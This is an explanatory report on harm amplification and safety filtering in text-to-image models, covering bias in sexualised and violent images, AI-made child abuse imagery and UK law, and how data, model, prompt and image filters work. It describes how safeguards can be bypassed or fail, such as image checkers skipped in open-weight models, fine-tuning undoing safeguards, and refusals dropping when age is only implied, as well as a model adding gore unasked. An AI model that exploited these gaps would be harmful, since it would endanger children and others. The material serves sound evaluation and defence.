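Distribution-based thresholds flag an image if it is unusually violent for its type of prompt. The team took 497,157 prompts written by people testing generative models internally, and made four images for each with Stable Diffusion 2.1, with no filters. They sorted the prompts into five bands by violence score. For each band they found the score that 95 percent of the images stayed below, then smoothed the five values by fitting a straight line. This method works even if the two programs use different scales, but it can't show how often the model amplifies harm, because it flags roughly the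 top 5 percent of the reference images however violent or peaceful they are.

The "bucket flip" method sorts prompts and images into the same five bands and flags any image in a higher band than its prompt. It needs no reference images, but the program that scores prompts and the one that scores images have to produce comparable scores.

Developers without safety classifiers can use CLIP, which represents words and images in a shared space. They measure how close the prompt is, on average, to 15 words such as "blood", "weapons" and "war", then do the same for the image. They flag the image if it is closer to those words than the prompt is by more than a threshold τ.

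The table applies all three methods to the picture of the frustrated person, with invented scores.

| Method | Prompt | Image | Rule | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-based thresholds | 0.15 | 0.65 | Flag images above 0.40, the threshold for prompts scoring up to 0.2 | Yes |
| Bucket flip | 0.15 (lowest band) | 0.65 (fourth band) | Flag images in a higher band than the prompt | Yes |
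| Distance in CLIP space | 0.20 | 0.27 | Flag increases of more than 0.05 | Yes |

The methods can also give different results. If the image had scored 0.25 for violence, the bucket flip method would still have flagged it, because 0.25 falls in the second band, but the score would have been well under the distribution-based threshold.

### Google's test on 1,125 images

To check the methods, Hao and colleagues used 1,125 pairs of prompts and images from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge in which people searched for failures in DALL-E 2 and three versions of Stable Diffusion. Five or six trained raters judged each prompt and each image separately. A pair counted as amplified if a larger share of raters found the image violent than found the prompt violent. The same rule applied to sexual content.

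| Method | Sexual: precision | Sexual: recall | Sexual: F1 | Violence: precision | Violence: recall | Violence: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-based thresholds | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Bucket flip | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Distance in CLIP space | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

All three methods did much worse on violence. Even the best, bucket flip, missed 45 percent of the violent cases, and 29 percent of the images it flagged were false alarms. Hao and colleagues suggest that the violence classifiers may be less accurate or the human labels for violence noisier. The CLIP scores are probably slightly too high, because the team chose the margin that gave the highest F1 score on the same images.

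The team then compared images of women and men, using the human ratings to identify images that were more sexualised or violent than their prompts and software to label perceived gender. Images of women were sexualised beyond the prompt significantly more often than images of men (p < 0.001), but the difference for violence was not significant (p = 0.492).

### Does "no difference" mean equality?

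A p-value of 0.492 means that if the true rates were equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about half the time. It doesn't mean the rates are equal. If a model added violence to 10 percent of its images of men and 13 percent of its images of women, a test with 300 images of each would miss that difference about four times in five.

This comparison used human ratings rather than the classifiers, so the poor F1 scores for violence don't affect it directly. But if the scores were poor partly because the ratings were noisy, that noise would also hide a gender difference. If raters caught 75 percent of the violent cases and wrongly marked 10 percent of the others as violent, the 3-point gap in the example would shrink to about 2 points. The scoring rule is sensitive to noise because a single rater can decide whether an image counts. A pair is classed as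 amplified if one rater in five finds the image violent and none finds its prompt violent.

A bigger problem is that, when assigning gender, the team discarded every image with no visible face or with equal numbers of women and men. This would have excluded a picture of one man hitting one woman. The comparison therefore provides very little evidence about violence between women and men, where one would most expect a difference.

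The challenge setting limits the sexualisation result too. Participants were looking for failures, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. If participants seeking sexual images mostly wrote prompts about women, while those seeking violent images wrote about everybody, part of the gender gap would come from their choice of prompts. The models were also old. The newest, Stable Diffusion XL 1.0, dates from 2023. The sexualisation result would be fairly weak on its own, but other researchers have found the same pattern with different methods.

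### Why models sexualise women

Part of the difference comes from the models' default clothing, which is more revealing for women than for men even in pictures that aren't sexual. In the audit of working and posing figures, Chakraborty and colleagues also looked at portraits from prompts that named no occupation. The share of figures with bare shoulders was about 60 percentage points higher for women than for men. The gap vanished when the prompt named an occupation, because the models put both in work clothes.

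Tuning can then push the pictures further. Developers often use reward models, programs that score how good a picture is, to select images or train image models. Many reward models learn from people's choices between pictures. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested what happens when software pursues these scores. They kept each image model fixed and searched for the starting noise with the best score:

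ε* = argmax R(G(ε, p), p)

G is the image model, ε is the noise, p is the prompt and R is the reward model's score. The software makes a picture, adjusts the noise slightly to raise the score, and repeats. The prompts were harmless, such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone", so any sexual content came from the image model or the search for a higher score.

The strongest effect came from PickScore, a reward model trained on the choices of anonymous users of a web app. With PickScore, the share of pictures that an NSFW classifier flagged rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men across three image models. Some figures became undressed or took up sexualised poses during the search. NSFW classifiers can be biased against pictures of women, but the team also measured how much of each figure was bare skin, which increased 2.3 times as much for women as for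 men.

The app's users probably preferred revealing pictures of women, and PickScore learned to score them higher. The experiment doesn't prove this, and it optimised the score for one image at a time, whereas companies mostly use reward models in training. But it shows that a score meant to measure quality can favour sexualised images of women. Other reward models had a different effect. On prompts that didn't mention gender, optimising for ImageReward turned more than 39 percent of the figures first labelled female into figures labelled male.

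Removing sexual pictures from the training data may not solve the problem. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) reports that even models marketed as trained only on safe data produced sexualised pictures when no one had tried to get around their safeguards. Prompts describing features often considered unattractive, such as frizzy hair, led to such pictures. Neutral prompts about women tended to give less sexualised pictures, though the human raters disagreed a lot about how sexualised the pictures were.

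### Sexualisation beyond women and men

Sexualisation also varies within a gender, depending on the words used to describe the person. For the prompt "black gay man", Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated a shirtless man. Hao and colleagues changed one word at a time while keeping the same starting noise. Replacing "black" with another race made little difference, but replacing "gay" greatly reduced the sexual content. An overall comparison of women and men would not show this, because it averages gay men with all other men.

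Transgender people face a similar problem. In *Stereotypes and Smut* (Ungless, Ross and Lauscher, 2023), six annotators examined 984 images from DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the smaller DALL-E mini. They found real or implied nudity in 12 percent of images for terms such as "trans woman" and 14 percent for "two-spirit", a term for some Indigenous North American gender identities. Both rates were significantly higher than for plain terms such as "woman" and "man". The rate was 8 percent for prompts with the word "cisgender", which means not transgender. Ungless and colleagues suspect the letters "gender" in a prompt may be enough to trigger nudity. These models are now old, and newer audits rarely include transgender people.

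### When users ask for nudity

Harm amplification does not cover sexual images that the user asked for. In *Investigating toxicity and Bias in stable diffusion text-to-image models*, Schneider and Hagendorff (2025) tested such requests on the ten most downloaded Stable Diffusion models on the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and CivitAI. They used ten prompts for sexual images of men, ten for sexual images of women and ten for sexual acts, and generated 20 images per prompt with each model.

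The classifier flagged more than twice as many images from the prompts for women as from the prompts for men. The models were also better at drawing naked women. About 54 percent of the male nudes left out the genitals, often by stopping at the waist, compared with 18 percent of the female nudes. Some of the men had female genitals. Schneider and Hagendorff infer that the training data contained far more naked women than naked men.

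A model that draws convincing female nudes but botched male ones puts women at greater risk from misuse, because it is more useful to someone who wants a fake nude of a woman. Commercial systems are stricter. *Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o* describes a small test in which ChatGPT-4o (2024) refused requests for naked or half-naked people of either gender.

### User-made models

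Many users who alter open-weight models share the results, mostly as adapters, which are small add-on files that let a model generate a particular style, character or person's face. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) studied more than 40 million images and 230,000 models and adapters on CivitAI, the most active site for sharing them.

The share of images that the site rated not safe for work rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent in December 2024. This category is broad. The site's ratings loosely follow American film ratings, and when the researchers compared women and men, they counted everything rated above PG, the lowest rating.

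In a sample of about 40,000 images, software identified 6.24 women for every man. It estimated the women's average age at 24 and the men's at 31. Of the images of women, 85 percent were rated above PG, compared with 74 percent of those of men. These figures imply about seven women for every man in the images above PG. That imbalance comes mostly from users depicting more women than men, and much less from the difference in ratings. The difference in ratings could also be inflated, because NSFW classifiers wrongly flag women more often than men.

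The tags that creators gave their models were far more lopsided. Of the models tagged "woman", 21 percent were also tagged "sexy", compared with 1.3 percent of those tagged "man".

These numbers reflect what users wanted, so they don't show what the models do by default. Wagner and Cetinic therefore gave the ten most downloaded standalone models the single-word prompts "woman" and "man", with the same settings and starting noise. Most of the women were nude, while many of the men wore professional clothes. The original Stable Diffusion models showed a milder version of this difference. The test used only one random seed, so it gives no reliable rates, but it shows that a user can get a nude by typing only "woman" into a popular variant.

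Creators may add sexual content without meaning to. An adapter learns from captioned pictures, and most creators let software write the captions. The researchers could identify the captioning software for about 11,000 popular models. More than 70 percent of those were trained on captions from tools based on Danbooru, an anime image site which has many sexual tags. About half of the models with readable captions had at least one tag from Danbooru's "sex" category, and 2.1 percent had the tag "rape". Some of these captions probably described sexual pictures accurately. But Danbooru has comparatively few tags for subjects such as nature or art history, so captions made with these tools are likely to describe sexual content in more detail than scenery.

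About 15 percent of the adapters (33,804) imitated real people. Actors were the most common targets among both women and men, followed by pornographic performers among women and public figures among men. CivitAI later banned such adapters, but users had already downloaded many of them, and about 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face.

### Race and violence

Schneider and Hagendorff also gave their ten models ten violent prompts, two each on domestic violence, gang violence, war, sexual violence and hate crimes. None of the prompts mentioned race. Software labelled 12.36 percent of the people in all the images as Black, and 25.45 percent of those in violent contexts.

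The overall figure is not a neutral baseline, because 30 of the 40 prompts were sexual and only 7.93 percent of the people in those images were Black. Averaging that with the 25.45 percent for violent images, weighted by the number of prompts, gives 12.3 percent, almost exactly the reported total. So the study compares violent images with a mixture of sexual and violent ones, and it has no figure for everyday scenes. AlDahoul and colleagues found that 33 percent of the people Stable Diffusion XL generated for "a photo of a person" were Black, which is more than the share in the violent images here. The two teams used different classifiers and mostly different models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show how much the choice of baseline matters.

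In *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) made a better comparison by having human raters label images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 for "positive" actions such as studying and "negative" ones such as fighting. Black people made up 16 percent of the figures in the positive actions and 45 percent in the negative ones. AlDahoul and colleagues similarly found that "criminal" produced mostly images of Black people. But Stable Diffusion 3, the newest of the ten models in Schneider and Hagendorff's test, showed almost no Black people for gang violence.

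### Attackers and victims

Men also outnumber women in violent scenes. Porikli and Porikli found that men made up 87 percent of the figures in Stable Diffusion 1.5's images of negative actions and 68 percent in those from the newer Flux-1. For positive actions, both models showed roughly equal numbers of men and women. Balestri, reviewing earlier work, mentions a finding that violent images of men are easier to generate than comparable images of women. If so, models or filters may restrict violent images of women more tightly, and counting the finished images would not distinguish that from a stereotype that men are violent.

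Neither result shows who was hurting whom. If 100 pictures each show a man and a woman fighting, the female share is 0.5 regardless of who the attacker is. If the man is the attacker in 90 of them, women make up 10 percent of the attackers and 90 percent of the victims, which a head count can't detect. Schneider and Hagendorff had pictures of domestic and sexual violence, where these roles matter most, but analysed the people in their violent images only by race.

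*Victim or Perpetrator?* (2020), an analysis of film scripts, found that women were more often the targets of violence and men more often the perpetrators. Image models could easily have learned the same pattern from the many film stills on the web, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Men and women could also be shown as victims equally often but of different kinds of violence. A picture of a wounded soldier and a picture of a battered wife would each add one victim to a count. OpenAI's paper *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) examined how the company's language model GPT-2 continued the words "The victim". The model associated the word "victim" with men slightly more than with women, but the published examples for men involved shootings, while one of those for women described a sexual assault.

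Researchers could adapt an existing test to fill the gap. In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (2024), Wan and Chang asked DALL-E 3 for two people with different roles in one picture. For jobs associated with men, this revealed much more bias than pictures of one person did. A version for violence could ask for "one person attacking another", have human raters label each figure's role and perceived gender, and calculate

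role gap = female share of victims − female share of attackers

The gap would be 0.8 for the 100 fights above and zero if women appeared equally often in both roles. The test should also include prompts that state the roles, such as "a woman attacking a man". Models sometimes swap the roles in a prompt, as with "boy feeding woman", and a swap in the attack prompt would show the woman as the victim.

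The missing evidence also matters for commercial systems. In the small test of ChatGPT-4o, the model refused all nudity but added dead people to a picture on the first request and blood on the third.

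## What are the risks to children?

Text-to-image systems expose children to two kinds of harm. Someone can use a system to make abusive or sexualised pictures of a child, including a child who has never used AI. Preventing this means refusing certain requests from everyone. Children who use a system can also come across violent or sexual pictures, which can harm them even if the people shown don't exist. To prevent that, the system's output has to be checked even when a child's request is harmless.

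### Abuse material in the training data

Until late 2023, anti-abuse researchers thought that image models produced abusive pictures of children by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photographs of children. The Stanford Internet Observatory then found that some models had also been trained on abuse images. Fortune (2023) reported that the group had found more than 3,200 suspected images in LAION-5B, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion. The Decoder reported that at least 1,008 of them were confirmed. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* traces the known images to a wide range of sources.

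The researchers used hashing, in which software turns an image into a short code and compares it with the codes of known abuse images. Nobody has to look at the picture, but the method can only recognise images that someone has already identified. The team also checked only part of the collection, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023), so the true number of abuse images is probably higher.

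Even so, 3,200 images in a collection of about 5 billion is fewer than one in a million. It isn't clear how much these images added to the models' abilities, and the older explanation may still be mostly right. A model that has learned from both pornography and photographs of children might produce abusive pictures even if its training data contained no abuse images. Removing known abuse images therefore doesn't make a model safe, but developers should still do it because each one records a crime against a real child.

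The observatory and its partners, including the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, reported the links to law enforcement. LAION took the collection offline and later republished it with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). Removing the links could not change models that developers had already trained on the old version. The observatory had wanted people to stop distributing image generators based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which it considered particularly vulnerable to this misuse.

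### How much AI-made abuse imagery is there?

The most regular counts of AI-generated child sexual abuse images come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK organisation that finds and assesses child sexual abuse material from around the world. In the first half of 2026, its analysts assessed 6,310 AI-generated images that met the legal definition of such material (bdnews24.com, *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, 2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) puts the count for all of 2025 at 4,512.

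The IWF also publishes other counts, which show quite different trends. The 2024 figures marked "about" are calculated from published percentage increases.

| What was counted | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI-made abuse imagery | 193 | 491 | – |
| AI-made images and videos | about 7,040 | 8,029 | – |
| AI-made videos | about 13 | 3,443 | – |
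| AI-made images | about 7,030 | 4,512 | 6,310 |

Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery rose by 154 percent in 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The total number of images and videos rose by only 14 percent, according to the foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). The two numbers can grow at different rates because one report can contain a single picture or hundreds.

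The 14 percent rise came entirely from videos, and the number of images fell by about a third. That makes 2025 a low starting point for the 40 percent increase reported in 2026 headlines. The half-year total for 2026 is below the total for all of 2024, but the same pace in the second half would bring the year to about 12,600, 80 percent more than in 2024. These comparisons are approximate because the published figures don't match perfectly. The image and video counts for 2025 add up to 7,955, not 8,029.

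These numbers depend on where analysts look and what people report to them, so they don't measure how much AI-made abuse material exists. Analysts may also mistake a realistic AI picture for a photograph and count it as one, and this will happen more often as models improve. The totals also don't show which systems people used. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) describes AI material as a relatively small proportion of all reports. The 491 reports were about 0.16 percent of the 311,610 it confirmed in 2025.

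Girls appeared in 98 percent of the 2026 images for which analysts recorded age and gender. This is a share of images, not of children, and the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* warns in its 2025 data that some creators make large sets of pictures of the same child. News reports gave the children's ages as seven to 13, but the foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026) also mentions children under two.

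### Harm to real children

Many of the children in AI-generated abuse images are real. The UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that offenders adapt ordinary image models by training them on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. The IWF found one web page linking to adapted models that produced likenesses of 128 named abuse victims. Offenders also use AI-generated images to groom and blackmail children.

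Pictures of invented children can also do harm. They give investigators more material to search for real victims, and the government argues that they make abuse seem normal. In 2025, 33 percent of the AI images and 65 percent of the AI videos fell into the most severe category in UK law, higher shares than for non-AI material.

Children report some of these cases through Report Remove, a UK service that works to stop explicit pictures of them from circulating. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of pictures that children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). The figures include ordinary photo editing, so they don't measure AI use alone. They probably also miss many cases, because a child has to know about a picture before reporting it.

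### The adultification study

A system can also sexualise children without producing anything illegal, for example by making a girl look older or dressing her in revealing clothes. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (Castleman and Korolova, 2025) tested whether this happens more to Black girls than to White girls. Adultification bias is the tendency to see Black girls as more defiant, more sexual and more to blame than White girls of the same age. Earlier studies of people link it to harsher treatment by schools and police.

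Castleman and Korolova tested Meta's image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1 and Playground 2.5. Each prompt asked for a girl in a dress and included her race, her age (10, 14 or 18) and one of three adjectives about her appearance. The researchers made 20 images for each combination, or 360 per system. They recruited 192 US adults to estimate the girls' ages and rate how revealing their clothes were on a scale from 1 to 5. Six people rated each image.

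Raters thought the Black 18-year-olds in Meta's images looked 2.2 years older than the White ones. In Playground's images, the gap was 3.5 years, and Black girls' clothes were 0.5 to 0.8 points more revealing at every age. For Meta, the clearest clothing difference was 0.27 points, at the youngest age. Stable Diffusion and FLUX showed no significant racial difference in clothing and no consistent one in apparent age.

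Stable Diffusion and FLUX had a smaller gap between Black and White girls than the other two systems, but at the two older ages they gave girls of both races more revealing clothes. A developer who checked only the gap would have rated these two systems better.

The raters may have had the bias the study was meant to measure. Castleman and Korolova used detailed rating scales and found high agreement between raters, but people who share a bias would also agree. Still, rater bias can't easily explain the whole result, because it should have produced a clothing gap in all four systems.

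The study also covered language models, which many image systems use to rewrite prompts. In one test, a model invented profiles for two misbehaving schoolgirls and gave one a suspension and the other a detention. The researchers supplied only the girls' names, which were typical of different racial groups. GPT-4o gave the Black girls suspensions more often, by 16 percentage points. A prompt rewriter with such associations might also describe Black girls as older or more mature, but Castleman and Korolova didn't test this.

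### Refusals when no age is stated

Meta's system was the only one of the four that refused any requests, and it refused only prompts that described the girl in a sexualised way. The researchers therefore used these prompts to look for racial differences, sending each version at least 15 times. They had to leave out Google's Imagen because it refused so many requests for pictures of minors.

The system refused less often when the girl was Black than when she was White or Asian, and the gap was widest at the youngest age. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with 15 requests per group, the test could detect only a large bias. Even a difference between 15 refusals for one group and 11 for another would not have been significant (p = 0.10).

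How the prompt conveyed age made a much bigger difference. When a prompt implied that the girl was a teenager but didn't state her age, refusals fell by 91 percent for Black girls and 74 percent for White girls, compared with prompts that stated a similar age. The safeguard apparently depended heavily on an explicit age. This dependence is a more serious problem than the possible racial gap because it weakened protection for both groups.

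A refusal rate is only indirect evidence of what a system will produce, because a system may accept a request and still return a harmless picture. The experiments ended in April 2025, and Meta may have changed its safeguards since then.

### Why the law limits testing

Researchers measure how often a system produces gore by asking it for gory pictures and counting the results. They can't do the same for child abuse images. In the UK and many other countries, making or possessing such an image is a crime even if a computer generated it, so a tester who got past a system's safeguards could be committing an offence.

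This affects developers as well as outside researchers. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they test for this material. As a result, they can't find out when their safeguards fail or check whether a fix has worked, and have to rely on indirect methods, such as searching training data for known abuse images or counting refusals.

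In November 2025, the UK government announced an exception that would let ministers authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to test models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The bill already allowed some testing for child abuse images. The amendments extended this to extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and other kinds of help with child abuse, such as advice on grooming.

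Under the plan described in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), an authorised tester would have a defence against specified offences committed during testing. Ministers could attach conditions to the authorisation, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw it. A tester who broke the conditions could be fined. Parliament would have to approve the regulations that set up the system, but not each authorisation. The government wanted the details in regulations because the technology changes quickly.

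The bill became the Crime and Policing Act on April 29, 2026, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DWF. The Act includes the power to create the testing defence, but testers can't rely on the defence until the regulations are in place.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator intended for child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Some news reports in October described this as already illegal, but the Act's official text in August still listed the offence as not yet in force. The offence has defences for people investigating or preventing crime, for the intelligence services and for Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. It doesn't apply to the developer of a general-purpose model that someone else later adapts for abuse.

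The testing defence lets companies test their models but doesn't require it, and the IWF wants binding rules that go further. Testing before release also has limited value for open-weight models, because an offender could download a model that passed every test and train it on abuse images. The test results would not apply to the altered version.

### Children as users

A child who uses an image generator may get a frightening or sexual picture without asking for one. Castleman and Korolova note that Meta has built its image model into its social media products, and that young people use platforms such as Instagram heavily. They also cite research suggesting that repeated exposure to sexualised text and images of Black women can worsen Black teenagers' body image. That research wasn't about AI-generated images, but it suggests that harm from them could build up over many images, even if each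 is too mild to be counted in a safety benchmark.

Benchmarks for violent and sexual images, including I2P, T2ISafety, T2I-RiskyPrompt and UniSAFE, do not adequately measure the risk to children because they apply the same standard of harm whatever the viewer's age. A picture of a wounded soldier may be acceptable for an adult but upsetting for an eight-year-old.

Multiplying the adult rate by a fixed number can't correct for this. In an invented example, two systems each make 1,000 pictures from requests a child might write, such as knights, sharks and haunted houses.

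| System | Unsafe for anyone | Unsuitable only for young children | Adult unsafe rate | Unsafe rate for young children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 40 | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| B | 10 | 10 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

System A is safer by the adult standard but worse for young children. A teenager might be comfortable with most of the 40 pictures, so a single rate for everyone under 18 could also be misleading.

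The prompts matter too. A child is less likely to write the risky prompts in these benchmarks than to ask for a shark and get one with a bleeding swimmer. A test for harm amplification would catch the shark picture, but it would miss a child who asked for gore and got it. A test for children could therefore add an upper limit and flag an image if

H(i) > min(H(t) + τ, c)

H(i) and H(t) are the violence scores of the image and the prompt, τ is the allowed increase, and c is the highest score acceptable for the child's age. Suppose τ is 0.1 and c is 0.3. If a prompt for a bloody battle and the resulting image both score 0.6, the image is no more violent than the prompt, but the test flags it because its score exceeds c.

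Even a low rate of disturbing pictures can matter for a child who uses a system regularly. If one picture in 10,000 is seriously disturbing, a child who makes 20 pictures a week has about a 10 percent chance of seeing at least one in a year. In a class of 30 such children, about three would see one.

Filters can also flag innocent pictures of children, so a test for young users should report refusals of harmless requests, such as a birthday party scene, alongside the unsafe rate. If a product has a stricter setting for children, the test has to use it. The test should also cover the adult setting, because some children will use an adult's account.

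## How do safety filters work, and what do they stop?

Developers can guard against harmful pictures in the training data, the model, the prompt and the finished image. A hosted system such as ChatGPT can combine all four, and in OpenAI's own tests about 1 percent of hostile prompts produced a harmful picture. Someone who downloads an open-weight model keeps only the protections built into the weights. In an October 2026 test of five open models with their external filters switched off, 89 percent of the pictures from gory prompts were violent.

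| Layer | Main cost | Typical failure | Does it survive a download? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Lost harmless pictures, and retraining after any change | Catches little except overt material | Yes, until someone trains the model further |
| Model | Some loss of picture quality | Weakens a concept without removing it | Only if the method changes the weights |
| Prompt | Refusals of harmless requests | An innocent prompt can produce a harmful picture | No |
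| Finished image | Computation spent on pictures nobody sees | Misses harms the classifier wasn't built to find | No, because users can leave it out |

### Removing images from the training data

A classifier scores every picture in the training data for nudity or gore, and the developer discards those above a threshold. The model then has less of this material to learn from, and users cannot reverse that by changing a setting.

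Even a good classifier makes many errors on a web-sized collection. Suppose 3 percent of 5 billion pictures are sexual, and a filter catches 95 percent of them with a false positive rate of 1 percent. It would leave 7.5 million sexual pictures in the collection and remove 48.5 million harmless ones. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) notes that data filters work only on overtly harmful material, such as pornography. If a developer discovers a gap in the filter after training, closing it requires training the model again.

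Filters remove harmless pictures unevenly. Women were heavily overrepresented in the sexual images that OpenAI's filters removed, so its models became less likely to draw women. For the next version, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023).

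Users of an open-weight model can also train it on the kinds of images missing from its original training data, as many creators on CivitAI have done with sexual images.

### Steering a model away from a concept

Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues published in 2023 along with the I2P prompts, changes how a diffusion model generates a picture but leaves its weights alone. It adds a term to the usual guidance formula. In simplified form:

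guided prediction = s(prompt) + w · [s(prompt) − s(no prompt)] − m · [s(unsafe words) − s(no prompt)]

The unsafe words are a fixed list of subjects such as violence, nudity and self-harm, and m sets how strongly the method pushes the picture away from them. The software sets m to zero wherever the prompt isn't moving the picture towards those subjects, so a bowl of fruit should come out almost unchanged. It also doesn't apply the method during the first few steps, because they settle the layout. At each later step, the method needs three estimates from the network instead of the two that ordinary guidance needs. The method is part of the software around the model, so anyone running the model at home can leave it out.

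Other methods change the model itself. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation* does this for models that build a picture piece by piece, choosing each piece from a codebook, a fixed list of visual patterns stored as vectors. The method looks for directions in the codebook that carry harmful content and removes them.

First, the model generates pictures from harmful prompts and judges for itself which results are harmful. It then rewrites each of those prompts, replacing the unsafe words and changing as little else as possible. The software compares the codebook vectors that the model uses for the two versions of each prompt and averages the differences:

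E = average of (F_unsafe − F_safe)

Backgrounds and other harmless details should mostly cancel out in the average, leaving the harmful content. A standard technique called singular value decomposition then finds the main directions in E, and the software subtracts them from the codebook W:

W_projected = W (I − λP)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. P picks out the part of each vector that lies in the harmful directions, and λ sets how much of that part to remove. If a codebook entry were (3, 4) and the harmful direction ran along the first axis, setting λ to 1 would change the entry to (0, 4).

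This also damages ordinary pictures, because the removed directions carry some useful detail. The last step repairs the codebook by training a correction, Δ, on safe pictures:

W_safe = W_projected + ΔQ

The matrix Q confines the correction to directions that played almost no part in E, so the repair shouldn't bring the harmful content back.

The table shows the share of images that classifiers flagged when the smaller, 1-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's Janus-Pro ran all 4,703 I2P prompts.

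| Category | Original model | Altered codebook | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 12% | 4% | 67% |
| Harassment | 31% | 15% | 52% |
| Hate | 38% | 19% | 50% |
| Violence | 39% | 21% | 46% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 23% | 43% |
| Shocking | 53% | 32% | 40% |
| Illegal activity | 25% | 17% | 32% |

The loss of quality was small. On ordinary captions, a CLIP-based score for how well pictures match their prompts fell from 30.5 to 26.1 after the subtraction, and the repair brought it back to 30.2. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated pictures differ statistically from photographs (lower is better), rose from 68.8 to 70.7. Repeating the whole procedure helped for about three rounds. By then the rate for violence had fallen from 40 to 20 percent, whereas a single round with the same 300 pairs of prompts left it at 23 percent.

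The relative reductions are more trustworthy than the absolute rates. For the larger Janus-Pro-7B, this test found sexual content in 9 percent of the original model's pictures, while the earlier study of DeepSeek's models found 74 percent on a selection of I2P prompts. The choice of prompts may explain some of that gap, but the judges must also have differed a great deal. The method depends on the model's own judgement, so it can't remove kinds of harm the model fails to recognise.

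A downloaded copy would keep the altered codebook, but Janus-Pro's original weights are already public, so the method protects only people who choose the safer version. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* cites research showing that people can also easily undo a model's safeguards by training it further on harmful pictures.

### Checking the prompt

ChatGPT Images 2.5 checks a request twice before it generates an image, according to OpenAI. A language model compares the request with the company's policies and refuses if it finds a violation. A second model, trained to reason about safety, then examines all input to the image generator, including any uploaded photograph. Three years earlier, DALL-E 3 relied on simpler tools, including lists of blocked words and a text classifier. ChatGPT also rewrote prompts to remove the names of public figures.

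Refusing a prompt before generation saves the computation needed to make a picture. But checking the prompt can't catch problems that the prompt gives no sign of. An early version of DALL-E 3 sometimes produced suggestive pictures for a prompt about a person enjoying a picnic in the park, and occasionally drew public figures whom the user hadn't named.

Filters also commonly block harmless content. When OpenAI built a classifier for sexual images, it first labelled its training pictures by whether a moderation tool had flagged the prompt. Many flagged prompts had produced harmless pictures, and a classifier trained on these labels wrongly flagged 22.3 percent of the harmless images in one test. A filter that refused flagged prompts would block many requests that would have produced acceptable pictures.

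None of this protection comes with a set of downloaded weights. The person who runs the model decides whether to check the prompts.

### Checking the finished image

The safety checker released with Stable Diffusion in 2022 is the best-known filter of this kind. It converts the finished picture into a CLIP embedding, v, and compares it with 17 stored embeddings of unwanted concepts. Each concept cᵢ has its own threshold, tᵢ. The checker blocks the picture if, for any of the 17,

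cos(v, cᵢ) > tᵢ

The filter measures closeness by cosine similarity, as CLIP's training did. If a picture scores 0.21 for a concept with a threshold of 0.20, and well below the thresholds for the other 16, the user still gets a black rectangle because one match is enough.

Three other concepts relate to children. Matching one of them doesn't block the picture, but it lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01. A score of 0.195 for the concept in the example would then also block the picture.

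Stable Diffusion's developers published the concepts its safety checker blocks as embeddings, without the words behind them. Rando and colleagues (2022) worked out the words and found that all 17 concerned sex or nudity. The checker therefore does not screen for gore. It also has the associations CLIP learned from the web, and it sometimes blocks harmless images and misses sexual ones. Because it is a separate program that runs after the model, users can generate images without it.

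DALL-E 3's classifier for sexual images also started from CLIP embeddings, but OpenAI trained a small network to score them instead of comparing them with fixed concepts. After OpenAI tuned the training and corrected the labels with help from a Microsoft image-analysis service, the false positive rate fell from 22.3 to 9.6 percent. The share of sexual images caught barely changed, at 87 percent.

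The classifier still missed pictures that were harmless except for one small area. OpenAI therefore trained it on harmless pictures in which a fifth of the image had been replaced with part of a sexual one. It also included matching pictures with harmless patches, so that the classifier couldn't succeed just by detecting the pasting. On 64 difficult pictures, this training raised the number caught from 31 to 41. Scoring three overlapping sections of each picture, rather than only the centre, raised the number to 50.

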